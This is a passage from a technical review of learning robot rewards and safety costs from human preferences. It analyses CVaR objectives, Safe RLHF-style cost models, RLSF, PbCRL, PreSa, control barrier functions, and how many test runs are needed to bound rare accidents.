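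Robots can already train with CVaR when their reward can be measured. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a family of walking policies with different degrees of caution. On a physical four-legged robot, a program tried the policies on unfamiliar terrain and used the return from each trial to find the best one within two minutes. A robot trained from comparisons would have to get those returns from its reward model or ask a person to compare the trials.

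## Learning a separate safety limit from feedback

A robot trained on a single learned return can make up for harm with speed, whichever risk measure it optimises. Some methods avoid this by asking people about safety separately. They learn one score for how well the robot does its task and another for the harm it causes, then train the policy to do the task well while keeping the harm score below a limit. Engineers already set such limits when they can write the harm score by hand, but here it has to be learned from feedback.

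Separate questions are also easier to answer. To choose between a fast trip that scuffs a crate and a slow one that doesn't, a person has to decide how much time a scuffed crate is worth. They don't have to make that trade-off if the program asks separately which trip did the job better and which was safer.

### A cost with a zero point

Dai and colleagues developed this approach for chatbots in *Safe RLHF* (2023). People compare pairs of answers for harm, separately from helpfulness, and also label each answer safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss for the cost model. For a pair of robot runs instead of chatbot answers, it is

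$$-\log g\big(\hat C(\tau^h)-\hat C(\tau^l)\big)-\log g\big(s_h\hat C(\tau^h)\big)-\log g\big(s_l\hat C(\tau^l)\big)$$

Here $g(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, $\tau^h$ is the run that the person found more harmful, and $\tau^l$ is the other run. The label $s$ is 1 for an unsafe run and −1 for a safe one.

The first term applies the Bradley-Terry model to harm. The other two push the cost of unsafe runs above zero and the cost of safe runs below it. Comparisons alone leave the zero point of a learned reward arbitrary, but the safe and unsafe labels set the zero point of the cost at the boundary between the two.

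Labels also make better use of rare accidents, because a person can label one collision without needing another to compare it with. But they don't show how bad the collision was. A scuffed crate and a broken hand both get the label "unsafe", and the comparisons that could show which is worse are as rare as before.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Once the program has a reward model and a cost model, it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is at most $d$. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) shows how Dai and colleagues turn this into a single objective:

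$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big(\hat R(\tau)-\lambda\big(\hat C(\tau)-d\big)\Big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. After each update of the policy, the program compares the recent average cost $\bar C$ with the limit and changes the penalty:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\bar C-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the robot is over the limit and falls when it is under.

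Suppose the workshop robot earns 10 points for a short trip and 8 for a long one, each collision has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.01 collisions per trip. With no penalty, the robot takes the short route and collides on 2% of trips, which is over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 100, the expected penalty on the short route is more than the 2 points it gains, and the robot switches to the long route. It now has no collisions, so $\lambda$ falls below 100 and the robot switches back.

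The best policy under this limit takes the short route on half of the trips, chosen at random. It averages 9 points and 0.01 collisions, the most the limit allows. A robot that gains from risk will therefore take as much risk as a limit on expected cost permits.

### Labels for every step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses only safe and unsafe labels. Its method, RLSF, starts with a known task reward and limit and learns the cost. The program cuts a run into segments, and an evaluator marks a segment unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe.

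The program then has to work out which steps were to blame. In principle, the chance that a segment is safe is the product of the chances that its steps are safe. Over 1,000 steps this product is nearly zero even if each step is safe with probability 0.99, which makes training unstable. RLSF instead copies the segment's label to every step in it and trains a classifier on the steps. For any state and action, the best estimate of the chance that it is safe is

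$$\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where the two counts say how often it has appeared in safe and unsafe segments. The program assigns a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Dangerous steps appear only in unsafe segments, so the classifier labels them correctly if the evaluator labels the segments correctly. But it can mislabel harmless steps. Suppose every workshop trip starts at the same dock, the evaluator labels whole trips, and 60 of the first 100 trips include a collision. The dock then appears in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones, so RLSF treats standing there as dangerous.

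All these errors overstate the cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the limit under the inferred cost also does so under the true cost, if the feedback covers every state. The guarantee does not apply to states the robot has never reached. Shorter segments reduce the overestimate but require more labels.

RLSF collects feedback on a run only if it contains enough unfamiliar states. This suits rare accidents, because a collision often leaves the robot in a position it has not been in before. In one comparison, RLSF used about 1,950 queries on average and learned better than methods that picked 2,000 runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

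A scripted teacher gave the labels in all of these experiments. On 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of the best run of an algorithm that was given the true cost. In a navigation task called Goal, with a cost limit of 40, its average cost was 35 and its return was 24.7, compared with a return of 26.2 for that best run. But this task needed a separate label for every step, because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly.

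### When the ranking is right and the average is wrong

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that a Bradley-Terry cost model can rank runs correctly and still misjudge whether a policy keeps its limit. Suppose that the limit is 20 and the policy produces four equally likely runs:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average | Limit |
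|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 | 10 | 15 | 75 | 25 | 20 |
| Learned cost | −3 | −1.5 | −1 | 5 | −0.125 | 0 |

The learned costs rank the runs correctly and place each one on the right side of the limit. But their average is below zero, so the program classifies the policy as safe even though its true average cost is 5 over the limit.

This error is likely when the true costs are heavy-tailed, with a few runs having far higher costs than the rest. Li and colleagues say this is typical in robotics because accidents lead to further accidents. A robot that has hit one obstacle is often in a bad position and soon hits another. The Bradley-Terry model tends to learn a more symmetric distribution, which shortens the high-cost tail and lowers the average.

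The error isn't inevitable, because the learned cost of a run is a sum over its steps. If the network learns a fixed cost for each collision, a run with ten times as many collisions has ten times the collision cost. However, training on the labels and comparisons only weakly corrects errors in this proportion, because the loss is almost flat once a high-cost run is clearly on the unsafe side.

### The dead zone

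Li and colleagues' method is called preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL). It keeps the comparisons but changes the loss for the labels:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_\tau\Big(\epsilon\log g\big(-\hat C(\tau)\big)+(1-\epsilon)\log g\big(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\big)\Big)$$

The label $\epsilon$ is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. The ordinary loss has $\delta=0$ and does little to raise an unsafe run's cost once that cost is well above zero. A positive $\delta$ creates a "dead zone" between 0 and $\delta$, and training pushes the costs of unsafe runs towards values above it. For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 3, raising $\delta$ from 0 to 1 makes the upward push from its label 2.5 times as strong.

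In the four-run example, a dead zone of 1 could raise the last run from 5 to 6. The average would then be 0.125, and the program would detect that the policy is over the limit.

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone always gives an unsafe run a higher cost than the ordinary loss would after the same amount of training. They conclude that the learned distribution has a heavier tail, but they prove only that high costs become more probable. Adding 1 to the cost of every unsafe run would do the same. Their proof treats each run's cost as a separate number, and in that setting the dead zone can never add more than $\delta$, whether the true cost is 21 or 2,000. The dead zone corrects the average by raising the cost of every unsafe run, but it does not recover how much worse some unsafe runs are than others.

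### More spread, and two rounds of labelling

PbCRL also rewards the cost model for giving different runs different costs. It adds the term

$$-\zeta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat C)}{\mathcal H}$$

to the loss, where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat C)$ is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of the preference labels, and $\zeta$ is a small weight. If every run had nearly the same cost, the policy would get almost no guidance on how to reduce it. Li and colleagues show that a larger variance raises the upper bound on the size of the policy's cost gradient, though this does not ensure that the gradient itself grows.

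They describe the variance as signal and the entropy as noise, but the entropy is a doubtful measure of noise. If the program shows each pair in random order, people choose the left and right runs about equally often, so the entropy stays near 0.69 however careless their answers are. In practice, the term probably just rewards variance.

The cost model first learns from 18,000 queries about runs recorded in advance. The policy then trains using that model, and the remaining 2,000 queries cover the policy's new behaviour. During this second stage, the program adjusts $\delta$ to bring the share of runs that the cost model classifies as unsafe closer to the share labelled unsafe. This makes the estimated frequency of violations more accurate but gives no information about their size.

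Li and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include suitable step sizes, training converges to a policy that is locally optimal for the learned cost. Whether that policy stays within the true safety limit depends on how well the learned cost matches the true one, which only experiments can show.

### PbCRL's results

The main tests used six simulated tasks and five random seeds. HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid have to move forward quickly, and every step above a set speed adds 1 to the cost. In Goal, Push and Button, a small robot has to reach a target, push a box or press a button, and every collision adds 1 to the cost. The Bradley-Terry baseline uses the cost model from *Safe RLHF*, adapted to robots. Each table cell gives the true average cost and then the return.

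| Task | Limit | Known cost | PbCRL | Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.8 / 2619 | 4.7 / 2367 | 5.6 / 2494 | 3.3 / 2084 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.9 / 3057 | 4.6 / 2659 | 4.9 / 2807 | 3.7 / 2415 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.0 / 5876 | 4.9 / 5247 | 5.9 / 5948 | 4.1 / 4816 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 24.3 | 8.2 / 5.8 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 41.9 / 4.1 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
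| Button | 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

On average, PbCRL stayed within every limit. In Goal it did so with almost no loss of return, but in Push its return was a third lower than that of the algorithm given the true cost.

The baseline exceeded the limit on every task except Walker2d, where its cost was 4.91 and its return was higher than PbCRL's, so the dead zone brought no benefit there. On the other two speed-limited tasks, the baseline exceeded the limit by 12% and 18%, compared with 20% to 35% on the navigation tasks. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation, since one collision can lead to another more easily than one fast step can lead to a long series of them. However, the baseline met the limit on Walker2d only narrowly, and when they repeated the test with a limit of 20, its cost was 20.4.

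In Button, the baseline correctly classified 82% of runs as safe or unsafe, compared with 80% for PbCRL, but still exceeded the limit by 27%. This is good evidence that accuracy on individual runs does not guarantee a correct average.

Li and colleagues attribute the caution behind RLSF's low returns here to feedback on long stretches of behaviour. They describe RLSF as a Bradley-Terry method, but it classifies single steps. In Goal, its inferred cost ended near 90 when the true cost was 8, so the robot always appeared to be far over the limit of 20 and the penalty would have kept rising. Chirra and colleagues got a much better result in Goal with labels for every step. The comparison shows that RLSF works poorly with coarse labels, which are easier to collect, but not that it works poorly in general.

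### What each part contributes

The baseline differs from PbCRL in several ways, so the ablations are needed to show which of them mattered. Changing the dead zone used in the first stage had a large effect:

| $\delta$ | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Goal: return | Push: cost (limit 35) | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 42.5 | 4.15 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 40.3 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 34.9 | 3.20 |
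| 2 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 30.9 | 2.96 |

Without a dead zone, PbCRL exceeded the limit by about as much as the baseline. The variance term mainly affected how quickly the cost fell. Halfway through training in Goal, the cost was 18.4 with the term and 24.8 without it, but both versions ended near 18.5. The final return was 23.4 with the term and 20.7 without it. Training failed when the term's weight was ten times larger, with a return of 6.5. Without the second stage of labelling, the cost in Goal was 22.7, so the recorded runs alone were not enough to keep the cost within the limit.

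Li and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy in Goal, training the baseline with stricter limits, down to 10. They report that this lowered the true cost but gave a worse trade-off with return. They add that a designer who learns the limit from labels has no number to lower. But the dead zone also has to be about the right size, and they could tell that 1 was better than 0.1 or 2 only because they knew the true cost.

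They also measured how far each learned cost distribution was from the true one. In Goal, the distance was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the baseline. With 10% of the preference labels wrong, the distances were 36.8 and 60.1. With 30% wrong, they were 82.8 and 79.6, so the baseline was slightly closer. In a driving task with a blocked road, the distances were almost equal even with perfect labels, at 5.9 and 6.0, yet the baseline broke the limit and PbCRL did not. A closer match to the true distribution therefore does not fully explain PbCRL's success.

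A scripted teacher answered all 20,000 queries on each robot task. The first stage used recorded runs from an agent trained with the standard algorithm for known costs. A designer who needs PbCRL because nobody can write down the cost would have to find recordings elsewhere, and those recordings might contain fewer runs close to the limit.

### The limit is on an average

*Safe RLHF*, RLSF and PbCRL all limit the expected cost. If the limit is 20, a policy that has a cost of 0 in 95% of runs and 400 in the other 5% meets it, because the average is exactly 20. A policy that has a cost of 21 in every run exceeds the limit, but a risk-averse designer would almost certainly prefer it. The Lagrange multiplier does not change this, since it gives every unit of cost the same weight.

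PbCRL makes the robot more cautious than the Bradley-Terry baseline does, but mostly by correcting an underestimate of cost. Its dead zone adds at most $\delta$ for each unsafe run, so a large dead zone also penalises frequent violations beyond their cost, but adds nothing extra for severe ones. In Goal, where the true costs are heavy-tailed, some runs probably cost far more than 20 even though the average is 18.5, and the reported averages do not show how much more.

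A limit on CVaR, computed over the highest-cost runs, would constrain the tail directly. At level 0.05, the policy that sometimes incurs a cost of 400 has a CVaR of 400, which exceeds a limit of 20.

Such a limit could work surprisingly well with a learned cost, because the labels have already fixed the zero point. Suppose that the cost model gives clean runs −2 and accidents 5, and that 5% of runs end in an accident. The average is

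$$0.95\times(-2)+0.05\times5=-1.65$$

so the policy passes a limit of zero. It would keep passing until the learned cost of an accident exceeded 38, a gap that saturated comparisons are unlikely to produce. The CVaR at level 0.05 is 5, so the policy fails a CVaR limit of zero even though the model has no idea how bad the accidents are. If only 1% of runs ended in an accident, the worst 5% would average −0.6 and the policy would pass again. The designer would have to choose a level no higher than the accident rate to be ruled out.

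Researchers have trained policies under risk limits with known costs, and Li, Ruan and Geng themselves published a method for limiting a quantile of the cost in 2025. Applying such a limit to PbCRL's cost model would require no new kind of feedback, only enough runs to estimate the tail of the cost distribution.

Researchers working on language models have started to replace the limit on expected cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods by Chittepu and colleagues. One of these, HC-RLHF (2025), requires high confidence that the trained model is safe. It builds on the Seldonian framework, which limits the chance that training on a finite sample produces an unsafe policy. This addresses uncertainty from limited data more than variation in harm between runs.

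RAD, from 2026, is closer to risk aversion because it constrains the whole distribution of costs through a dominance condition. In the standard form of dominance, the new policy must be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost. A policy that has a cost of 400 in 5% of runs would fail against a reference whose cost never exceeds 100, whatever their averages. Using RAD on a robot would require a reference policy that is already acceptably safe, and the dominance condition would still miss differences in severity that the cost model had not learned.

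### Learning from recordings alone

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, object to fitting a cost model because a robot's cost builds up over hundreds of steps, and so do the errors in a learned cost. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, receives one cost at the end. Their method, PreSa, trains the policy directly on recorded segments. People compare pairs of segments by how well the robot did the task and label each segment safe or unsafe, so they don't have to compare segments by harm.

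For the comparisons, PreSa uses Hejna and colleagues' contrastive preference learning. For the labels, it gives each segment a score $\psi$ that measures how much more likely the segment's actions are under the new policy than under the one that training started from. Segments that score above the average $\bar\psi$ count as predicted safe. The policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb E\Big(g\big(y\,(\psi-\bar\psi)\big)\Big)\ge p_{\min}$$

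where $y$ is 1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, and $p_{\min}$ is 0.9 or 0.95 in the main experiments. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this as before. In effect, the policy has to make safe behaviour likely and unsafe behaviour unlikely.

This constraint applies to the average probability of classifying a segment correctly, not to the amount of harm. Gong and colleagues first define acceptable policies as those that classify every segment well, but the program enforces only the average. A policy could score 0 on 1% of segments and 0.96 on the rest, and still average 0.95.

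PreSa's weights can still make it cautious about rare accidents. Suppose the recordings contain 500 long trips, 490 clean short trips and 10 short trips that end in a collision. If the robot acts identically on every short trip, equal weights would make the clean trips outweigh the collisions, as in Zhang and colleagues' method. PreSa instead fixes the total weight of the safe segments relative to the unsafe ones. In one group of experiments, safe segments had twice the total weight of unsafe ones, so the 10 collisions would count about as much as the 490 clean short trips. In another, unsafe segments had ten times the total weight of safe ones, so the collisions would count about 20 times as much as the clean short trips.

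The designer's choice of weights therefore sets how much risk the robot accepts. The weights make accidents count for more than their probability, as risk aversion requires, but every unsafe segment has the same weight, however serious it is. On four tasks, removing the weights raised the average cost from 0.29 to 3.72 times the limit. However, most segments were unsafe in three of these tasks, so the experiment did not test rare accidents.

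Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) presented a short version at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, and report that PreSa consistently satisfies the constraints. But in the full results, PreSa's average cost was within the limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks, compared with 12 for a version of *Safe RLHF* adapted to recorded data. In one benchmark, PreSa's average cost was 0.78 times the limit on a selection of ten tasks, but 1.23 times the limit over all 21. A hopping robot exceeded its speed-related limit almost sixfold. PreSa also received less reward on average than the adapted version in all three benchmarks, partly because the adapted version was often unsafe.

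In one test, PreSa learned from human feedback, which RLSF and PbCRL did not use in their robot experiments. People compared and labelled recordings of a simulated car at an intersection and in a U-turn, then judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each run.

| Method | Safe runs, intersection | Safe runs, U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% |
| Contrastive preference learning with one overall comparison | 80% | 73% |
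| *Safe RLHF*, adapted | 70% | 55% |

In the overall comparison, people considered speed and safety together, so the table supports asking about them separately. The evidence is limited because the test used ten runs per method and three seeds. If that means thirty runs per method, PreSa's lead over the single question at the intersection is two runs. A car that drives unsafely on 13% of its runs is also far from ready for road use.

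Gong and colleagues also prove that the safety score measured on $N$ segments is close to the true average score, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. They conclude that a policy that looks safe on the recordings will, with high confidence, stay safe in use. The proof assumes that new segments come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, but a new policy behaves differently and produces different segments. The guarantee therefore covers how well PreSa classifies behaviour like that in the recordings, but not how the robot will behave under the new policy.

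### A barrier around the danger

Control engineers can sometimes give a stronger guarantee with a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The controller allows only actions that satisfy

$$\dot h\ge-\kappa h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If it starts with $h$ at $h_0$, then $h$ never falls below $h_0e^{-\kappa t}$ after time $t$, so it never reaches zero.

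Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a person standing still, and let $h$ be the distance in metres minus 0.5. With $\kappa=1$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2.5 metres away, but only at up to 0.2 metres per second from 0.7 metres. If the policy proposes a faster approach, the controller replaces it with the closest permitted action.

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues combined preference learning with control barrier functions in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2022). The two fit together because a barrier leaves some choices open, such as the value of $\kappa$ in the example. People could compare runs with different values and settle on an approach that feels neither too cautious nor alarming. Every value keeps the robot at least half a metre from the person, so even careless answers couldn't cause a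 collision.

The guarantee holds on every run, provided that the engineer's model correctly predicts how actions change $h$, the sensors measure the distance accurately, and the motors can always produce a permitted action. A heavy robot cannot stop instantly, so its barrier must allow for braking distance, and also for the person's speed if they may walk towards the robot.

Someone also has to write $h$, which is easy when the limit is a distance but much harder when it concerns a driving style that passengers find dangerous, the kind of limit Li and colleagues want to learn. Other researchers have learned barrier functions from expert demonstrations, but Li and colleagues object that these are expensive and sometimes impossible to collect. If people's comparisons determined $h$ as well as $\kappa$, the robot would reliably stay inside the region that $h$ classified as safe, but that region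 could include dangerous states.

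## What the tests show about real robots

Only experiments can show whether a learned reward or safety limit keeps a robot out of danger. So far, researchers have tested the risk-averse methods almost entirely on simulated robots, usually with a program instead of a person giving the preferences.

| Method | Who answered | What acted | Source of danger | Size of the test | Worst outcomes reported |
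|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-PbRL, by Zhao and colleagues | Scripted teacher | A 4-state problem and a simulated running robot | None beyond low returns | 50 trials on the small problem | Only through regret measured by CVaR |
| UA-PbRL, by Xu and colleagues | Scripted teacher; people for four datasets | Simulated robots | Noise and random penalties added by the researchers | 100 runs for each of 4 seeds | Yes, the average of the worst 10 runs |
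| PbCRL, by Li and colleagues | Scripted teacher | Simulated robots and cars | Speed limits, obstacles and traffic | 5 seeds | No, only average cost |
| Prospect-theory learner, by Tung and colleagues | Scripted teacher | A simulated robot | Simulated pedestrians | 50 runs per action, 5 seeds | No, only regret |
| Method for reversed answers, by Ni and Lai | Scripted teacher with some answers reversed | A two-step problem | None beyond low returns | 10 trials | Only through regret measured by CVaR |
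| PreSa, by Gong and colleagues | Scripted teacher; people for two driving tasks | Simulated robots and cars | Speed limits and unsafe driving | 10 runs per method and 3 seeds in the human test | No, only average cost and the share of safe runs |

None of these tests used a physical robot, and only PreSa's evaluators judged safety.

Li and colleagues argue that scripted teachers make results reproducible and that asking people during training would be too expensive. Each of PbCRL's robot tasks used 20,000 answers. At three to five seconds per answer, the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments, one person would need 17 to 28 hours per task. The real figure would be higher, because those contractors watched clips of a second or two and PbCRL compares whole runs.

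A scripted teacher computes its answers from the same reward or cost that researchers later use to score the robot. If a near miss has zero cost, it does not affect the answers, even though it might alarm a person watching. These tests therefore measure how well a program recovers a known rule, but not whether people's answers reflect that rule.

The dangers in the tests also occur more often than real accidents should. In the running tasks with human labels, Xu and colleagues subtract 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step where the robot exceeds a speed limit. A robot that runs too fast for 50 steps has a 99.5% chance of at least one penalty. It loses an average of 7 points per fast step, so even a risk-neutral robot might slow down if it were trained on the true reward.

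### What the common benchmarks leave out

B-Pref, a benchmark from 2021, combines simulated walking and manipulation tasks with scripted teachers that imitate human errors. Some occasionally pick the wrong clip from a pair, and others skip pairs or give more weight to the end of a clip. The usual score is the robot's average return relative to that of a robot trained on the true reward.

*SENIOR* (2025) uses similar tasks to test a way of choosing more informative comparisons. Its simulated robot opens, closes, locks and unlocks doors and windows, and presses a handle. The teacher always prefers the clip with the higher reward. These tasks work well for measuring how many comparisons a method needs, but an average return would not reveal that a robot occasionally trapped someone's fingers in the door.

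Uni-RLHF (2024) provides human labels for recorded runs, including runs from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot data. Xu and colleagues note that the original D4RL tasks are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A risk-averse robot has no uncertain outcomes to avoid in such tasks, so Xu and colleagues had to add random penalties.

Safety Gymnasium measures harm separately from task reward. Its navigation tasks count every collision as 1, whatever the robot hits and however hard. Li and colleagues describe runs of 1,000 steps, in which a new target appears whenever the robot reaches the old one. With a limit of 20, a robot can collide 20 times per run on average and still pass. The benchmark can show which of two methods leads to fewer collisions, but a pass does not mean the robot could work near people.

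*Assistax* (2025), a benchmark for robots that physically assist people, comes closer to measuring injury. It sets preferred ranges for contact force and speed, and penalises new contacts after the first touch to stop the robot from poking the person. Together, these preferences make up 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per step. This fixed share leaves little room to make an injury count far more than an uncomfortable touch. The benchmark also gives the robot the preferences directly, so it does not test whether a program can learn them from comparisons.

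### Preference learning on physical robots

Outside the risk-averse literature, researchers have trained physical robots from preferences. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists several ways to do this for large robot models, including feedback on physical runs and comparisons of recorded runs.

*SENIOR* follows its simulated tests with four tasks on a physical robot. Torne and colleagues also collected preferences and fine-tuned policies in physical experiments. The robot has to wait for people's answers, which *Residual Reward Models* (2025) calls a significant bottleneck. That paper starts from an engineer's rough reward and uses comparisons only to learn a correction. This might help with rare accidents. If the engineer's reward already contained a large collision penalty, people's answers would be unlikely to shrink it much, because people would prefer a trip without collisions anyway.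 But the engineer would again have to choose the penalty.

Two other projects let people intervene while the robot moves. *OHP-RL* describes three tasks on a Franka robot arm, in which a person corrects undesirable behaviour and the program treats the corrections as preferences. In one task, the arm must approach a bell from above and press it safely. A reward for ringing the bell would not distinguish a careful press from a blow, so the program learns the difference from the corrections.

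Xia and colleagues' method, HAPO, also learns from interventions. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) reports physical tests on precise hole-packing tasks under various disruptions.

Having a person ready to intervene is sensible, but it makes the accident rate harder to interpret. An intervention stops a dangerous movement before anyone knows how it would have ended, so it is recorded as a near miss instead of an accident. If people intervened on 5% of trips and prevented every accident, the robot's accident rate without them could be anywhere from zero to 5%. More cautious supervisors would also intervene more often with the same robot.

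No published trial appears to have used CVaR or another risk-averse objective to train a physical robot from people's comparisons. *SENIOR* builds on PEBBLE and a similar method, both of which maximise expected return. Zeng and Dixit used CVaR for a walking robot, but its reward was measured rather than learned from people.

### How many runs it takes to see a tail

With 100 test runs, CVaR at level 0.1 is the average of only ten runs. On the workshop's short route, where 2% of trips end in a collision, the true CVaR at this level is −2. But the chance of seeing no collision in 100 trips is

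$$0.98^{100}\approx0.13$$

In that case, the estimated CVaR would be 10, and the short route would look safer than the long one, whose CVaR is 8. About 5% of tests would have at least five collisions, which would make the estimate −20 or lower.

Training the robot again with other random seeds does not solve this problem, because each seed produces a different policy. Xu and colleagues ran 100 tests for each of four seeds. All 400 tests help evaluate the training method, but only 100 of them apply to any one policy that a factory might install.

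A test without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If $n$ independent runs all finish without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound $p$ on the accident rate satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$.

| Runs without an accident | Highest accident rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At one minute per trip, 3,000 trips take 50 hours. If one of them ends in a collision, the researchers need about 4,700 trips in total to support the same claim. The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, so collision-free trips through an empty workshop would not show that the robot was safe in a crowded one.

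Comparing two policies can take even more runs. If one policy collides on 2% of trips and the other on 1%, researchers need about 2,300 trips with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The worst outcomes are worth reporting even when violations are common. In one of Xu and colleagues' mazes, UA-PbRL averaged 5.2 violations per run, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 50.8, so nearly all the violations occurred in that tenth. In Risky Ant, UA-PbRL cut average violations by 63%, but by only 43% in the worst tenth of runs.

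CVaR cannot distinguish a bad run from a much worse one if both get the lowest possible return. In another maze, three of the four comparison methods had a CVaR of exactly −60, with no variation between seeds, which suggests that the return could not fall any lower.

### Making danger more common

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by creating dangerous situations more often than they normally occur. Suppose a simulator sends people into the short route more often, so that 20% of trips end in a collision instead of 2%. To estimate the normal collision rate, researchers count each collision as a tenth of one. A hundred of these trips then give about as precise an estimate as 1,225 ordinary trips.

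This correction works only if the researchers know how often the situation normally arises. If they don't know how often people step into the route, the test can show how the robot reacts but not how often it will hit someone. The test also misses any danger that nobody thought to include. The simulator may be wrong about friction or the force of an impact, and to check such details on a physical robot, researchers have to use something like a padded dummy in place of a person.

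Training may also require a higher proportion of dangerous examples. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) train a network to estimate the risk of a robot's movements. For a simulated navigation task, they sampled 100,000 movements and discarded safe ones until at least 5% of the data were violations. They explain that the network would otherwise have had too few violations to learn what was unsafe.

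The same idea could help when people compare trips. If half of the workshop trips they saw ended in a collision, about 125 of 500 random pairs would have a collision in both trips, instead of an average of 0.2. People could then say which collisions were worse. The program would still have to use ordinary trips to estimate how often collisions happen, because the selected trips would overstate the frequency by a factor of 25.

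### Accidents during training

Tests of a finished policy don't count the accidents that happened while the robot was learning. If a robot practises for 10,000 trips with an average collision rate of 2%, it will collide about 200 times, even if it never collides under its final policy.

Learning from recordings avoids new accidents, but making the recordings can itself be dangerous. For Risky Ant, Xu and colleagues trained two agents online for 1,000 episodes each. One maximised the mean return and tended to cross the noisy region, which is harmless in a simulator but could damage a physical robot. PbCRL's recordings avoid this problem only because they came from an agent that already had access to the true cost.

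*Bresa* offers one way to protect a robot while it practises. One policy chooses a large movement, which the controller divides into small steps. Before each step, the network estimates the risk. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the controller interrupts the movement and a separate recovery policy takes over. The risk is checked at every step because a movement that looked safe at the start can become dangerous if the robot drifts or an obstacle moves.

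In *Bresa*'s contact task, a robot arm without a camera feels its way through a maze, moving a peg 30 mm wide along a channel 50 mm wide. The researchers trained the policy in a simulator before transferring it to a physical arm. They report that *Bresa* significantly reduced violations compared with a method that checked the risk only when choosing each large movement. The researchers defined the violations themselves, so people's preferences played no part. A cost function learned from safety labels could replace those definitions, but the checks would then miss any danger that the labels didn't cover.

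### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would separate what a method learns from what it maximises. The robot could cross a workshop where at least two kinds of accident are possible, such as scuffing a crate and hitting a padded dummy. People would spend the same time answering questions for each method and see the same selection of accidents.

The researchers would use these answers to fit a single reward, a distribution over rewards, and a task reward with a separate safety cost. They would train two policies from each, one using averages and the other using CVaR. For the separate cost, one policy would limit the average cost and the other would limit its CVaR. If both policies trained on the single reward hit the dummy, but the CVaR policy trained on the distribution avoided it, the more likely cause of the collisions would be the missing information about the reward.

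A second group of people would choose between routes with stated delays and accident rates. Their choices would give values for the accidents independently of the comparisons. The researchers could train two more policies on these values, again using the mean and CVaR. A ninth policy would use the ordinary learned reward with a hand-set collision penalty, since this is the simplest alternative.

With five seeds and 3,000 test trips for each trained policy, the experiment would require 135,000 trips, or 2,250 hours at one minute each. This is feasible in a simulator, which can run many trips at once. On a physical robot, the researchers could compare the two most informative policies. If their collision rates were 2% and 0.5%, about 860 trips with each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference and take 29 hours in total.

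The researchers would have to choose the CVaR level, the hand-set penalty and any other settings before seeing the true accident rates. In the tests of PG-BROIL and PbCRL, some of these choices relied on results that a designer would not have. The researchers would then report delivery times and the number of accidents of each kind, separately for training and for the finished policy. If the hand-set penalty prevented as many serious accidents as CVaR with no more delay, it would be the better choice for that task.
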